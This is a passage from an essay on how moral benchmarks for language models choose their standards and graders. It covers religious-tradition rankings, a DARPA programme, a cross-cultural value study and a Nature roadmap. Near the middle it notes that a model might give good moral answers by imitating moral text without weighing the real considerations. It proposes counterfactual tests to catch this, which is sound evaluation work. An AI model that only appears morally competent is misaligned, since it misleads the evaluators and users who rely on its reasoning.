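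They can reply that other people can check the claim "this model's answers agree with the Nicene Creed", whereas there is no procedure that everyone accepts for checking "this model is good". A Muslim or an atheist can grade the same answers and find that the Coalition's scholars were too generous. Voorhees's experiment at TREC suggests a direct test, in which seven other scholars, some of them Catholic and Orthodox, would apply the same marking scheme. If the ranking stayed about the same, it would depend on the stated standard and not on the particular graders.

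The reply works only if people who cite a ranking also state its standard. The Coalition calls its main score "theological reliability", a name that leaves out whose theology is meant, and a company whose model ranks first on EigenBench could easily advertise it as the kindest model. Developers also still have to decide which standard a model should follow when the user hasn't named one.

Choosing people instead of principles raises the same question. In the Moment, a DARPA programme, tests whether an algorithm decides as chosen human decision-makers would when experts have no agreed answer, such as whom to treat first on a battlefield. That can be checked too, but the result depends on who was chosen. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026), 35 people living in 22 countries sorted 140 moral statements by priority, with a fixed number of places at each level. Their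 answers formed three viewpoints. Twenty-two people gave most weight to compassion and protecting others, eight to civic decency, and five to liberty and accountability. An average of all 35 would mostly reflect the first group. Zheng and colleagues compared 12 language models with the three viewpoints, which they describe as a reference for this sample, not as universal morality.

In a *Nature* roadmap, Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) argue that evaluations should test more than agreement with a standard. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model might produce good answers by imitating moral text. Moral decisions also depend on many considerations at once, and a model used around the world has to deal with people whose values differ.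 They therefore call for tests to catch imitation as well as tests that confirm good performance.

None of the three benchmarks does all of this. MoReBench comes closest to examining reasons, but a model's stated reasoning may mention the right considerations without having produced the answer. Testers could check for this by changing one consideration at a time. If the chess tournament were cancelled, the argument for keeping the tutor's help would be much weaker, and a model that had weighed the tournament should become more willing to cut back. If only the students' names changed, its advice should stay the same. The AI Christian Benchmark's paired questions begin to address the problem of differing values by showing how much a model's answers change when a user names a tradition. Testers could do the same with Islam, Buddhism or secular humanism, and have people from each tradition grade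 the answers.
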